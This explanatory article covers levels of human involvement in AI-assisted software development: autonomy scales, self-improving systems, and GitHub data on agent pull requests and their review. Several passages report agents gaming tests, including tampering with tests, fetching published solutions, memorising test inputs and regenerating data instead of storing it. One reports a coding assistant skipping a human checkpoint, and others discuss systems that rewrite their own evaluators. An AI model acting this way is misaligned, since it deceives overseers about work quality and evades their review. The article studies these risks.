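# Levels of human involvement in automated software development: from assisted coding to systems that revise their own tests and evaluators

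## The jobs in software development and who can hold them

Software development is deciding what a computer program should do, writing it, checking it, and maintaining it once people depend on it. A program consists of code, which is text in a programming language that a computer can carry out. A large product may have millions of lines of code, which its programmers keep in a shared store called the code base or repository. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of this work. AI models that write code came into wide use in the early 2020s, at first as a kind of autocomplete that suggested the next few lines to a programmer, and many now work as agents.

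An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, run commands, see the results and act again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. The software that turns a model into an agent is called the harness, and it consists of the prompts (written instructions to the model), tools, memory and stopping rules around the model. A harness is text and code, so people can rewrite it, and so can an agent if they let it.

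An agent may be good at one part of software development and have no role in another, so this section divides the work into eight jobs: specifying, writing code, writing tests, diagnosing failures, reviewing changes, merging them, releasing them, and designing the evaluator that defines success. One person may do all eight in a small firm, while a bank may spread them across eight departments.

### One repair, from complaint to release

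Suppose a company has customers in the United States and Britain. A British customer agrees to pay a bill by 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April. The company's billing program reads the date as 4 March and charges a late fee on 5 March. The customer complains.

Somebody now has to specify what the program should do instead, by writing requirements such as "read dates in the order usual in the customer's country". That requirement doesn't cover the customer with no country on file, the American firm that pays from a London office, or the fees that the company has already charged. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the difference between the written requirements and what people actually want the requirement gap. Their main example is a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. An agent assigned to speed one up achieved a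 sixfold gain, and its version passed every correctness test. Because the trial data were predictable, the agent's version regenerated the values on demand without storing them. Nobody had written down that the program must store the values.

Writing code produces the change itself, here perhaps ten lines that look up the customer's country before reading the date. Bad code may fail to do what the specification asks. It may also meet the specification but damage something else, for instance by rereading the dates in old records so that settled accounts look overdue. Agents have added a new fault by calling on ready-made software packages that do not exist, and Krentsel and colleagues report that attackers register those names in advance.

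A test is a program that runs other code and reports whether it behaved as specified. One test for the repair would enter 03/04/2026 for a British account and check that the program reads it as 3 April. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a standard guide to the profession, defines testing as a check on a finite set of cases from a usually infinite range, so the choice of cases matters a great deal. A test with the date 05/05/2026 would pass whether the program read the day or the month first. Tests can also fail correct programs, as when a test expects the exact words "3 April 2026" and the program prints "03 April 2026". Passing wrong work is usually called a false positive, and failing correct work a false negative.

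Suppose the new code passes the new test but fails an old one, which covers a customer with no country on file and expects the American date order. Diagnosis means working out why the software failed and where the cause lies, and it produces an explanation someone can act on. The fault here might lie in the new code, in the old test, or in a specification that doesn't cover such customers. If someone hastily decides that the old test is out of date and deletes it, the program will start to misread dates for this other group of customers.

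The repair then goes to review. Its author opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code base that others can examine before anyone accepts it. On GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code, the pull request page shows the description, the results of automated checks, and a line-by-line comparison of old and new code (GitHub, *Pull requests*). A reviewer either approves the change or asks for revisions. Poor review lets faults through, and it is hard to spot afterwards because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the code. Finding bugs has never been the main purpose of review. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, from long before agents, in which defects accounted for 14 per cent and general improvements to the code for 29 per cent.

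Merging a change means accepting it into the shared code base. It can take a single click, but every other programmer then builds on the new version, so a bad merge can break the work of people who had no part in the change. According to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*, anyone with permission to write to the repository can merge. GitHub can also merge a change automatically once it meets the project's conditions, so this job can be automated without AI.

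Releasing the merged code puts it into use for customers. If the repair is faulty, thousands of people can receive a wrong bill on the same night. Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing in stages, with a tested way to return to the old version: first replay and simulation, then a run, invisible to users, on a copy of live traffic, then a small group of customers, then everyone. The billing company could calculate April's bills with both versions and compare them before sending any.

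### Tests, evaluators and what counts as better

The eighth job, which underlies the other seven, is designing the evaluator, which turns a piece of work into a verdict or a score. The evaluator may be a set of tests, an AI judge, a person, or a proof checker, which is a program that verifies a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. While a single test covers one case, the evaluator determines whether the work as a whole is good enough, and it may use hundreds of tests or none. For the billing repair, someone could design the evaluator by choosing a rule such as "all tests pass and one engineer approves" or "complaints about dates fall by half".

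A carelessly chosen evaluator can measure the wrong thing. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight. An evaluator that reads only the conversation will pass the agent even if the reservation doesn't exist, while one that checks the airline's database will not.

Two reasonable evaluators can also disagree about the same work, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, took programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades solutions by running tests. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review 296 pull requests from AI agents without knowing where they came from. The maintainers would have rejected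 roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for their own inconsistency. They accepted only 68 per cent of a sample of human changes that the projects had already merged. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that broke something else or did not solve the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so the figure is a poor guide to current models, but it is better evidence of how well tests substitute for a maintainer's judgement.

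Benchmarks also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. Some tests enforced details that the task description never mentioned, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

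This matters more once an agent works towards a score. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or its output, "where 'better' is defined by some evaluator". Whoever controls the evaluator therefore decides what counts as an improvement. For example, an agent might spend the night on the billing program, trying several hundred versions and keeping the one with the best score. If the score is the share of tests passed and the agent may edit the tests, deleting the failing ones counts as an improvement. Hiding the complaint form would also count as an improvement if the agent were scored on reducing the number of complaints.

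Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluator without doing what it was meant to measure. A fixed evaluator, one that the system being improved cannot change, prevents the system from deleting tests. It does not prevent cases like the complaint form and the key-value store, where the agent leaves the evaluator alone and exploits what it omits. Reward hacking can be common. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports experiments by Alibaba's Qwen Team in which a model solved 29 per cent of benchmark problems by illegitimate means. The known tricks included fetching the published solution and tampering with tests. After the team filtered out badly posed tasks and added a monitor of how the model worked, that share fell below 1 per cent and legitimate solutions rose from 40 to 61 per cent.

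One defence is the held-out test, which the agent never sees and which nobody uses to choose between versions. If the company picks the best of several hundred versions by their held-out scores, it starts to favour versions that were lucky on those particular tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used held-out tests to measure how far visible test scores overstate a program's quality. Its 30 programming tasks ranged from a small file reader to an entire operating system kernel. The visible tests covered features one at a time, and the held-out tests combined them, as a billing test might combine a British date with a late fee. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and held-out scores widened with the size of the program. Near the bad end of the range (the 90th percentile), the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase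 in code.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too strong. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly hacking. Others built features that worked individually but failed when combined, which looks more like ordinary bad engineering. The distinction may not matter much to a company about to release the program, since the visible tests gave false assurance in both cases.

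When the evaluator itself has to change, people need a way to tell whether the new one is better than the old. They can use a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as fifty old bills that the company's accountants have worked out by hand.

### Where the person stands

Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by who validates a change. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change before it takes effect. For the date repair, an engineer would read the ten lines of code and approve them. With a human on the loop, checks run automatically while people audit outcomes and control release. The date repair might merge automatically once the tests pass, and the engineer would look over the week's changes and a sample of bills before release. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies changes without human review, so a customer may be the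 first person to notice the repair. Published scales of autonomy divide the same range into numbered levels.

Usage varies considerably, mostly in what "on the loop" means. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) distinguishes being in the loop from being on it by how people respond when they dislike what an agent has produced. People in the loop correct the code, while people on the loop change the harness so that it produces better code next time. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses "on the loop" for a person who watches alerts and steps in only on exceptions. The same study examined a public collection of agent loops and found human approval in 36 per cent of them, concentrated on actions that were destructive, involved money, or affected live systems or the outside world. A single project can therefore keep a person in the loop for releases and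 on the loop for everything else.

### Doing, vetoing and being accountable

A person's place in the loop does not determine who is accountable for the result. A person or agent does a job if they produce its output, and holds a veto if their refusal stops the work. The accountable person or organisation has to explain a failure and bear its consequences. In the billing case, an agent may write the repair, an engineer may be able to reject it, and the company will have to refund the fees, even though its directors have never seen the code.

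A human veto is reliable only if the agent cannot skip the checkpoint where it applies. With autocomplete, no line entered the code until the programmer typed or accepted it, so the check was unavoidable. An agent can finish a long series of changes before anyone looks at them. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes this happening during the construction of a grading system. The finished system required a human to accept or override every AI grade, but the project that built it had stated its own equivalent checkpoint only as a preference, and the coding assistant skipped it. The remedy was a hard gate at which the assistant must stop. Even a hard gate doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the work. Farrag and Saber observe that one GitHub control requires a click, but that a user who clicks without reading gets through just as easily.

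A person can become accountable for an agent's work by signing it. Under *A-SAW* (2026), a procedure in which agents draft documents about a system's design, a draft carries the agent's name until a human expert has reviewed it, and the practitioner who signs it takes responsibility for it. More often, a contract assigns responsibility in advance. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding agents with the legal terms of seven providers, and found that most of those terms make the customer responsible for checking the output, regardless of how much of the work the agent did.

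Cursor, one of the four tools, shows how far the three roles can separate. It offers a product that assesses pull requests and approves those below a risk level the customer sets, but its terms leave the customer responsible for evaluating whatever it suggests. Farrag and Saber consider these compatible, since a customer can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible for it. They object that the record of an approval does not show whether a person or the product made the judgement, so nobody can later use it to establish that the customer did the checking.

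## Published scales of autonomy in software development

Numbered levels of automation predate AI coding tools by several decades. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. At the first level the person does the whole job. At the fifth the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At the tenth the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person.

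A single number poorly describes the autonomy of a machine that does several things at once. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed giving each of four functions its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the billing case, an agent could score high on gathering information, because it searches the customer records unaided, and low on carrying out actions, because only an engineer can release the repair.

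Scales for software mostly copied a simpler model, the levels of driving automation. Neubig (2024), in *Levels of Autonomy in AI-enhanced Software Engineering*, summarises the version from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which starts at Level 0, a car with no automation. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it can handle both, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain settings, such as motorways, and the driver must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a restricted area, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

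### Six scales for software

Neubig, who was then helping to build the open-source coding agent OpenDevin, ranks AI systems by the range of work they can do, from completing a line of code to handling every development task. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by how broad an instruction they can act on. It distinguishes agency, the capacity to carry out a plan towards a given goal, from autonomy, the capacity to set goals. A Level 3 agent is given a technical goal, such as "add a caching layer", and works out the code changes. A Level 4 agent is given a mandate, such as keeping a payment service reliable, and sets the goals needed to meet it.

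Dan Shapiro's scale, published in January 2026, describes what remains for the person to do. Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, lists its six levels, numbered zero to five. They range from "spicy autocomplete", through AI that acts as a junior developer and has every line reviewed by a person, to the "dark software factory", where no person looks at the code. Willison had seen one team, at StrongDM, work in that last way.

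*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines each level by what the agent may do without permission and what a person must still approve. The paper focuses on security. At L3 the agent starts running commands, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine, and at L4 it can reach shared systems before anyone has checked the work.

*Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) borrows more from the driving standard than the other scales do. It classifies a tool by the task, the conditions under which the tool works, and who has the fallback responsibility, the duty to recover when something goes wrong. It also adopts the standard's minimal risk condition, the safe state that a failing system has to reach, such as a car stopped at the roadside.

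Anderson (2026) bases the six levels of *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* on the feedback around the agents and rejects autonomy as the measure. This feedback consists of written instructions at Level 2, measurements of the agents' work at Level 3, and automatic responses to those measurements at Level 4. Anderson considers a team reckless, not mature, if it gives agents full freedom without measuring the results.

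| Scale | What it measures | Level 3 | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neubig | Range of tasks the AI can do | Whole tasks of particular kinds, such as writing tests | Largely independent work in any setting |
| Hassan and colleagues | Breadth of the instruction the agent can act on | A technical goal becomes a plan and code | A general mandate becomes goals in any technical domain |
| Shapiro, as listed by Willison | The person's remaining role | Full-time reviewer of AI code | Specifications go in, software comes out, nobody reads the code |
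| *Levels of Automated Code Generation* | Delegated task, conditions and fallback | Multi-step tasks within limits, with a person as fallback | Any software work, including all recovery |
| Anderson | Feedback built around the code base | The team tracks how well agents perform | Agents find faults, merge and roll back, while people set policy |
| Jha and colleagues | What a person must still approve | Individual commands or risky steps | Policies and exceptions only |

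"Level 3" therefore means something different in every row. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds the same variety in scales for agents generally, some of which measure the agent's performance, some its role towards the user, and some the user's role towards it. Anderson's scale fits none of these groups because it rates the code base and its surroundings.

### The evidence behind the scales

Neubig and Hassan and colleagues illustrate their levels with existing tools but do not test them. Jha and colleagues adapted theirs from two earlier scales. The 142 studies in their survey concern security threats and do not test the levels. In a post also called *The Five Levels*, Shapiro reports having seen "dozens of companies" try to put AI to work on code, each moving through the same tiers. Shapiro was in a position to make this useful observation, but it isn't a dataset that others can check.

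*Levels of Automated Code Generation* reports a more formal test. Three raters, independent of the authors and the vendors, classified 30 configurations of AI coding tools from public documentation with the vendors' names removed. All three agreed on 28 configurations and differed by one level on the other two. The final count was six at L1, nine at L2, fifteen at L3, and none at L4 or L5. This is good evidence that different readers can apply the definitions consistently. However, the raters did not run the tools, so the result doesn't establish how the tools behave or whether a higher level brings better software.

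Anderson's record is the most detailed, though it covers one maintainer and one project. Anderson began building KubeStellar Console in December 2025, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Code. The console is a dashboard for managing Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. In the first two weeks the agents wrote code very quickly, but each session started with no memory of earlier decisions, and the same mistakes came back daily. In the next two weeks Anderson wrote instruction files, including a guide that covered about 90 per cent of the reasons for rejecting the agents' pull requests.

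The project spent its second month on tests. It added 32 suites that ran every night, and its tests covered 91 per cent of the code. One drag-and-drop test passed only 85 per cent of the time because of a timing problem. A person can rerun such a test, but here the results determined which changes could merge, so good repairs failed at random. Anderson spent three days fixing the test.

Once measurements were in place, the system began to adjust its own assignments to agents based on how often Anderson accepted each category of change. In one category Anderson had merged 11 pull requests and closed 129, so the system stopped assigning work there. By the fourth month, agents were finding faults and preparing repairs overnight for approval in the morning. Anderson then built Hive, a program that coordinates several agents and lets them merge verified changes without human involvement. In its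 first week, Hive closed at least 36 issues and merged at least 20 pull requests, and Anderson reports no production incidents from them.

Merged pull requests rose from 16 a day in January to 81 a day in April. Anderson attributes the increase to the infrastructure, and the April surge specifically to Hive. But Hive can't have caused much of that surge, because it had been running for only about a week when the data end on 26 April, and the 20-odd merges credited to it are fewer than the project averaged per day that month. Closed issues rose even faster, from 4 a day to 150, but by then the system was filing issues itself, so some of the closed issues were its own.

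Anderson also concludes that a project cannot skip levels. A single project that moved through the levels in order can't show this, because nobody tried skipping one. Anderson acknowledges that the report has survivorship bias, that a dashboard is not safety-critical software, and that one week is too short to judge the top level. The instructions and tests may well have helped as much as Anderson believes, but testing this would require comparing similar projects with and without them.

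### Scales for systems that improve themselves

All six scales mainly concern agents that work on a product. Researchers who study self-improving systems use other scales, because in their field it matters whether a system changes its work, itself or the standard for judging both.

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues place such systems on a grid. One side lists three arrangements for validating a change (human in the loop, human on the loop and closed loop), and the other lists four things a system might improve (its behaviour in use, what it learns in training, its evaluator, and the process of AI research itself). If the billing agent rewrites its own instructions after each failed repair and an engineer audits the results every week, it is improving its behaviour in use with a human on the loop. If it also rewrites the tests that determine whether a repair is acceptable,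 and nobody reviews them, it is improving its evaluator in a closed loop.

Nearly all the surveyed papers describe systems with a human on the loop. The closed-loop row has few entries, and Chen and colleagues regard its evaluator cell as the most consequential, since a system there rewrites its own definition of "better". The grid is approximate because they sorted papers largely by keywords in titles and abstracts, and because companies publish only part of what they do. It also takes the objective as given, so it doesn't show whether an evaluator is still measuring the right thing. A system that improved its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research methods would appear as three separate entries, because the grid doesn't show how a system changes over time. Anthropic's stages of AI-driven AI development, by contrast, form a sequence, from people writing all the code to agents that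 build their successors.

In a survey of 549 works, Wang and colleagues (2026) arrange self-improvement in five levels, L0 to L4, from changes to outputs up to changes to the evaluation criteria. Tencent Hy (2026), the AI team at the Chinese company Tencent that announced the survey, gave the survey's core principle as "no update should control the only evidence used to accept itself". Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, draw on the survey to separate four kinds of change. The billing agent might correct a single answer, save a note that affects later repairs, alter its procedure for proposing improvements, or alter the tests and therefore what counts as a successful repair.

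Duan and colleagues (2026) place changes to a system's own improvement procedure at L5, the top of their scale. Such a change doesn't necessarily make the system better at improving, and *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains how they divide the level into structural and effective L5. Structural L5 requires later versions to inherit and reuse the changed procedure. Effective L5 requires evidence, from independent assessment under comparable budgets, that the change produces better successors.

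Few studies offer controlled evidence that a system's procedure for making improvements has itself become better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, and 26 of them claimed a better procedure. Of those, 23 reported a related comparison, but only four ran an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting system with the same budget. Without the same starting system, the later procedure may look better only because it had a better system to work on.

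### One repair on three scales

Suppose an agent fixes the date fault in the billing program, writes tests for the fix, runs them and opens a pull request. An engineer merges the request without reading it. The company has no instruction files for its agents and keeps no record of how well their changes turn out.

This is Level 4 on Shapiro's scale. The engineer is closer to a manager of agents than to the full-time code reviewer of Level 3. Nobody read the code, which is an argument for Level 5, but the billing company has made much less effort to show that its software is sound than the team Willison describes, which put a huge share of its agents' work into doing so.

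*Levels of Automated Code Generation* puts the same repair at L3. Staron, in *Levels of automated code development*, summarizes L3 as the level at which a system carries out multi-step tasks within limits and a person remains the final fallback. If the repair charges the wrong customers, the engineer has to correct the error. On Anderson's scale, the company is at Level 1, because it has neither written its preferences down for the agent nor measured the results.

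The levels are therefore 4, 3 and 1, and different changes would alter each one. If the engineer starts reading every pull request, Shapiro's level falls to 3 and the other two stay the same. If the company writes instruction files, only Anderson's level rises. If a supplier becomes responsible for recovering from bad repairs, the level under *Levels of Automated Code Generation* may rise to L4. Jha and colleagues would probably assign L4 whether or not the engineer reads the code, since at that level a person approves the finished pull request.

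None of these verdicts depends on who wrote the tests. If the agent misunderstood the date rule, it may have put the same mistake into its tests, which would then pass. The principle in Tencent Hy's announcement concerns agents that modify themselves, but it also applies here, because the agent produced the only evidence for accepting its own repair.

### Objections and replies

The billing example supports a common complaint that one number hides differences between jobs. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, objects to scales that combine how much freedom a person gives one agent with how well that person coordinates many. An engineer might closely supervise ten agents or leave a single one alone overnight, and there is no obvious way to rank the two on a single scale. Osmani proposes separate axes for agency and orchestration, but then combines them into six levels on the grounds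 that orchestration only becomes important near the top.

Some evidence suggests that the same tool suits some jobs better than others. In *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice*, Mersch, Johns and colleagues (2026) report a five-month study at Siemens, where 500 volunteers used Claude Code and returned 405 survey responses. About 73 per cent of the feedback on understanding large code bases was positive, compared with 62 per cent for suggesting ways to restructure the code and 59 per cent for carrying them out. These figures reflect the opinions of people using the tool on real projects, not measured error rates.

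Several authors respond by setting levels for each kind of task. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) recommends more automation for routine, well-specified changes and stronger supervision for ambiguous or safety-critical work. Smals Research has a separate maturity scale for restructuring old code. Under *Soei* (2026), a proposed system for recording evidence about coding agents, an agent earns a level for one class of task by meeting a set standard, and loses it if its results deteriorate, for instance after a change of model. Under these proposals, the billing company could treat date repairs and tax calculations differently. But they don't rate the jobs within one repair separately, so the agent that writes both the code and the tests still gets a single level for both.

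A related objection is that levels describe how people use a product, not the product itself. Jha and colleagues accept this in their definitions, under which the same agent works at L2 when a person approves each change and at L4 when it works unattended. *Levels of Automated Code Generation* likewise assigns a level to a particular configuration, task and set of conditions, never to a brand. Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, goes further and treats the level as a property of the repository.

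Even a configuration may be too coarse a unit for rating autonomy. Mersch and colleagues, whose own spectrum has six steps, found that engineers commonly move along it within one session, allowing more autonomy while they explore and less as they settle on a solution. The researchers consider this a sensible way to control risk. No single level would have suited all the work in a two-week trial at the German firm EKS, in which developers worked only by prompting an AI model, in a programming language they did not know. They produced prototypes quickly, but the approach often failed on detailed back-end work, and many participants could not explain the code.

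Critics have also challenged the driving levels as they apply to cars. The blog post *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful* argues that the levels are not steps on a path, because Level 2 systems assume an attentive driver and many of their designs could never become reliable enough to drive an empty car. This criticism is weaker for software, where people can move an agent from L2 to L4 by changing its permissions.

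The analogy is weaker in other respects. Software development involves at least eight jobs rather than one. A driver may have seconds to take over, whereas an engineer can leave a pull request open for a week, and a company can often restore the previous version of a program after a bad release. The level numbers don't reliably correspond either. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operating area, but Neubig's Level 4 coding agent needs close human supervision of the final product.

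Hassan and colleagues defend the comparison as a shared reference for charting progress, even if the details do not all match. Fallback responsibility is probably the most useful concept to carry over, because it concerns who deals with a failure rather than how capable the tool is. It also helps to explain why *Levels of Automated Code Generation* has no entries above L3. Farrag and Saber found that most providers' terms leave the customer responsible for checking the output, and a more capable model would not by itself change those terms.

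## GitHub: from accepted suggestions to pull requests opened by agents

GitHub released Copilot, its AI autocomplete for code, in 2021. As a programmer types, Copilot predicts the rest of the line or a whole function and shows the prediction in grey. The programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. In the billing program, an engineer might type the comment "read the date in the customer's usual order" and get the next five lines as a suggestion.

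The engineer still holds all eight jobs and has handed over only some of the typing. A careless engineer can accept a bad suggestion, but it is short and appears where the engineer is working. Albert Ziegler and colleagues found that the share of suggestions Copilot users accepted was the best predictor of how productive they felt. It took controlled trials to find out whether users were in fact faster.

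### Three trials of speed

In 2022 Sida Peng and colleagues, from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. A randomly chosen half had Copilot. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, which is 55.8 per cent less time (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 89 per cent). The task was small, and nobody had to fit the code into an existing program. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) contrasts this result with research by the consultancy McKinsey, in which junior developers took 7 to 10 per cent longer on some tasks.

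In METR's early 2025 trial, sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for several years, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in chat and agent features. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

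In August 2025 METR began repeating its study with newer tools and more developers: 10 from the original study and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code bases. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the returning developers and from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the new ones.

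METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, because the trial had started to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

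The timing had become unreliable too. By late 2025, some of METR's participants set an agent to work and turned to an unrelated task while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long the first task had taken. The three results don't form a trend, because the Copilot trial had timed people who wrote code with help, not people who handed tasks over, and because freelancers writing a small server have little in common with maintainers of a large project.

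### How an agent turns an issue into a pull request

Suppose someone files the British customer's complaint as an issue in the billing company's repository. An issue is GitHub's name for a written report of a fault or a request for a change. An engineer assigns the issue to an agent, as they might to a colleague. The agent works in a temporary computing environment with its own copy of the code. It reads the issue and any instruction files, finds the code that handles dates, and edits it.

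The agent then runs the tests. If one fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and runs the tests again, perhaps many times. When it finishes, it saves its changes on a branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the main version untouched, and opens a pull request describing what it did. GitHub runs any automatic checks the project has set up, known as continuous integration (CI). A reviewer might comment that the change also affects American accounts, and the agent can read the comment and revise its work. Finally, someone merges the pull request or closes it.

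The agent now writes the code and does much of the testing and diagnosis. The engineer specifies the work, which may take only a sentence, and decides whether to accept the result. Reading the code is now a separate step that comes only after the whole change is finished.

People still start most of this work. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, shows that 18.0 per cent of sessions started from an assigned issue. About 42 per cent started when a person mentioned the agent on an existing pull request, either in a comment (29.5 per cent) or in a review (12.8 per cent). Failed automatic checks started 1.9 per cent, and alerts about security, quality or test coverage started 0.3 per cent. Another 10.8 per cent came through other programs, such as the messaging service Slack, and some of those may have started without a person's involvement.

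### How many pull requests agents open

GitHub published its annual activity report, Octoverse 2026, on 28 October. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, agents drafted 17 per cent of new pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 per cent in September. The September share amounts to 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as agents drafted in March. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* reports that commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request, rose from 1.4 billion in April to 7.4 billion in September.

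Pull requests with no detected agent also increased. The percentages imply roughly 90 million of them in March and up to 165 million in September. People may have opened more, or undetected agents may account for part of the rise. The figures exclude spam and pull requests from GitHub staff and from bots that GitHub could identify.

*Agent Trends*, from the coding-agent index Amplifying, gives a lower figure: it found an agent's mark on 32.5 per cent of the public pull requests sampled up to 27 September. A lower figure is to be expected, because Amplifying can't see private repositories and, according to its *Methodology*, 13 of the 35 agents it tracks work under the developer's own identity and leave no public trace that it can attribute.

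Octoverse's 40 per cent figure concerns who wrote the first draft, which a person may have requested, corrected or rejected. The same report shows that in February, GitHub users merged 83 per cent of agents' pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86 per cent of other pull requests. By September the agents' rate had risen to 90 per cent, while the rate for other pull requests had barely changed. Better models, easier tasks or less careful checking could explain the rise. New repositories also produced about 55 per cent of all commits from June onwards, and a new repository may have only one person who can merge pull requests. Amplifying warns that its own merge rates include developers who merge their own work in solo projects, so the rates measure how much work was accepted, not how much someone else reviewed.

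### Who reviews them

GitHub records who commented on, approved and merged each public pull request, and several groups have used these records to study whether people check agents' work. Their results conflict, mostly because the groups define "reviewer" differently.

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, analysed 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, across 2,361 projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). In 78.9 per cent of cases, one person both reviewed the agent's work and contributed code to it (though the paper's count of 19,488 is nearer 77 per cent). In another 9.8 per cent, one person reviewed the work without adding to it. More than one person took part in the remaining 11.3 per cent.

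Heavier use of agents did not bring in more reviewers. In *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026), Raida said that most agent pull requests had a single reviewer, even in small projects that handled more than 30 of them in the three months. Projects merged 81.2 per cent of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3 per cent of those that several people handled. These similar rates don't show that a second reviewer is useless, because single reviewers mostly dealt with new features and groups mostly with repairs, and the data don't cover whether the merged code later failed.

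The study also cannot show how often nobody reviewed an agent's work, because all five of its categories include a reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma and colleagues, 2026) used the same large collection of agent pull requests, AIDev, and found that many had no review and that agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites that paper's finding that 61.4 per cent of the pull requests had no record of a human review.

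The two studies are probably measuring different kinds of recorded activity. Raida and Hou identified participants from several kinds of activity, including merging and closing a pull request, while Duma and colleagues looked for a recorded review. A maintainer who merges a pull request without writing anything, whether or not they read the code, will appear in the first study's data but not in the second's.

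The rate may also have changed quickly. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) retrieved the full pull request histories of a sample of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share was approaching 14 per cent, the steady rate for pull requests written by people. However, Agarwal and colleagues warn that such findings can reverse under equally reasonable ways of counting. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. In 40.1 per cent of agent pull requests, nobody other than that developer examined the work.

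In a more recent sample, Amplifying's *Autonomy* found that a person had reviewed 45.5 per cent of 268 merged agent pull requests. These were merged between 16 July and 14 August 2026, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. A few months earlier, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* had put the share at 55.7 per cent of 230. With so few cases, chance alone could move either figure by about six points. Amplifying also samples around 120 pull requests from most agents, however many each one opens, so an obscure agent can count for as much as a popular one. The 45.5 per cent is therefore not an estimate for GitHub as a whole.

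Amplifying counts a pull request as human-reviewed only if the reviewer is neither a bot nor the pull request's author. This rule may explain some of the large differences between agents. In the summer sample, the share counted as human-reviewed was 79.5 per cent for GitHub Copilot, 44.4 per cent for Claude Code and 32 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. Copilot's cloud agent opens pull requests from its own account, so the engineer who assigned the task can count as the reviewer. If Claude Code opens one through the engineer's account, the engineer is the author, and reading every line doesn't count as a review. The account used can't be the whole explanation, because Devin also has its own account and its share was 32 per cent.

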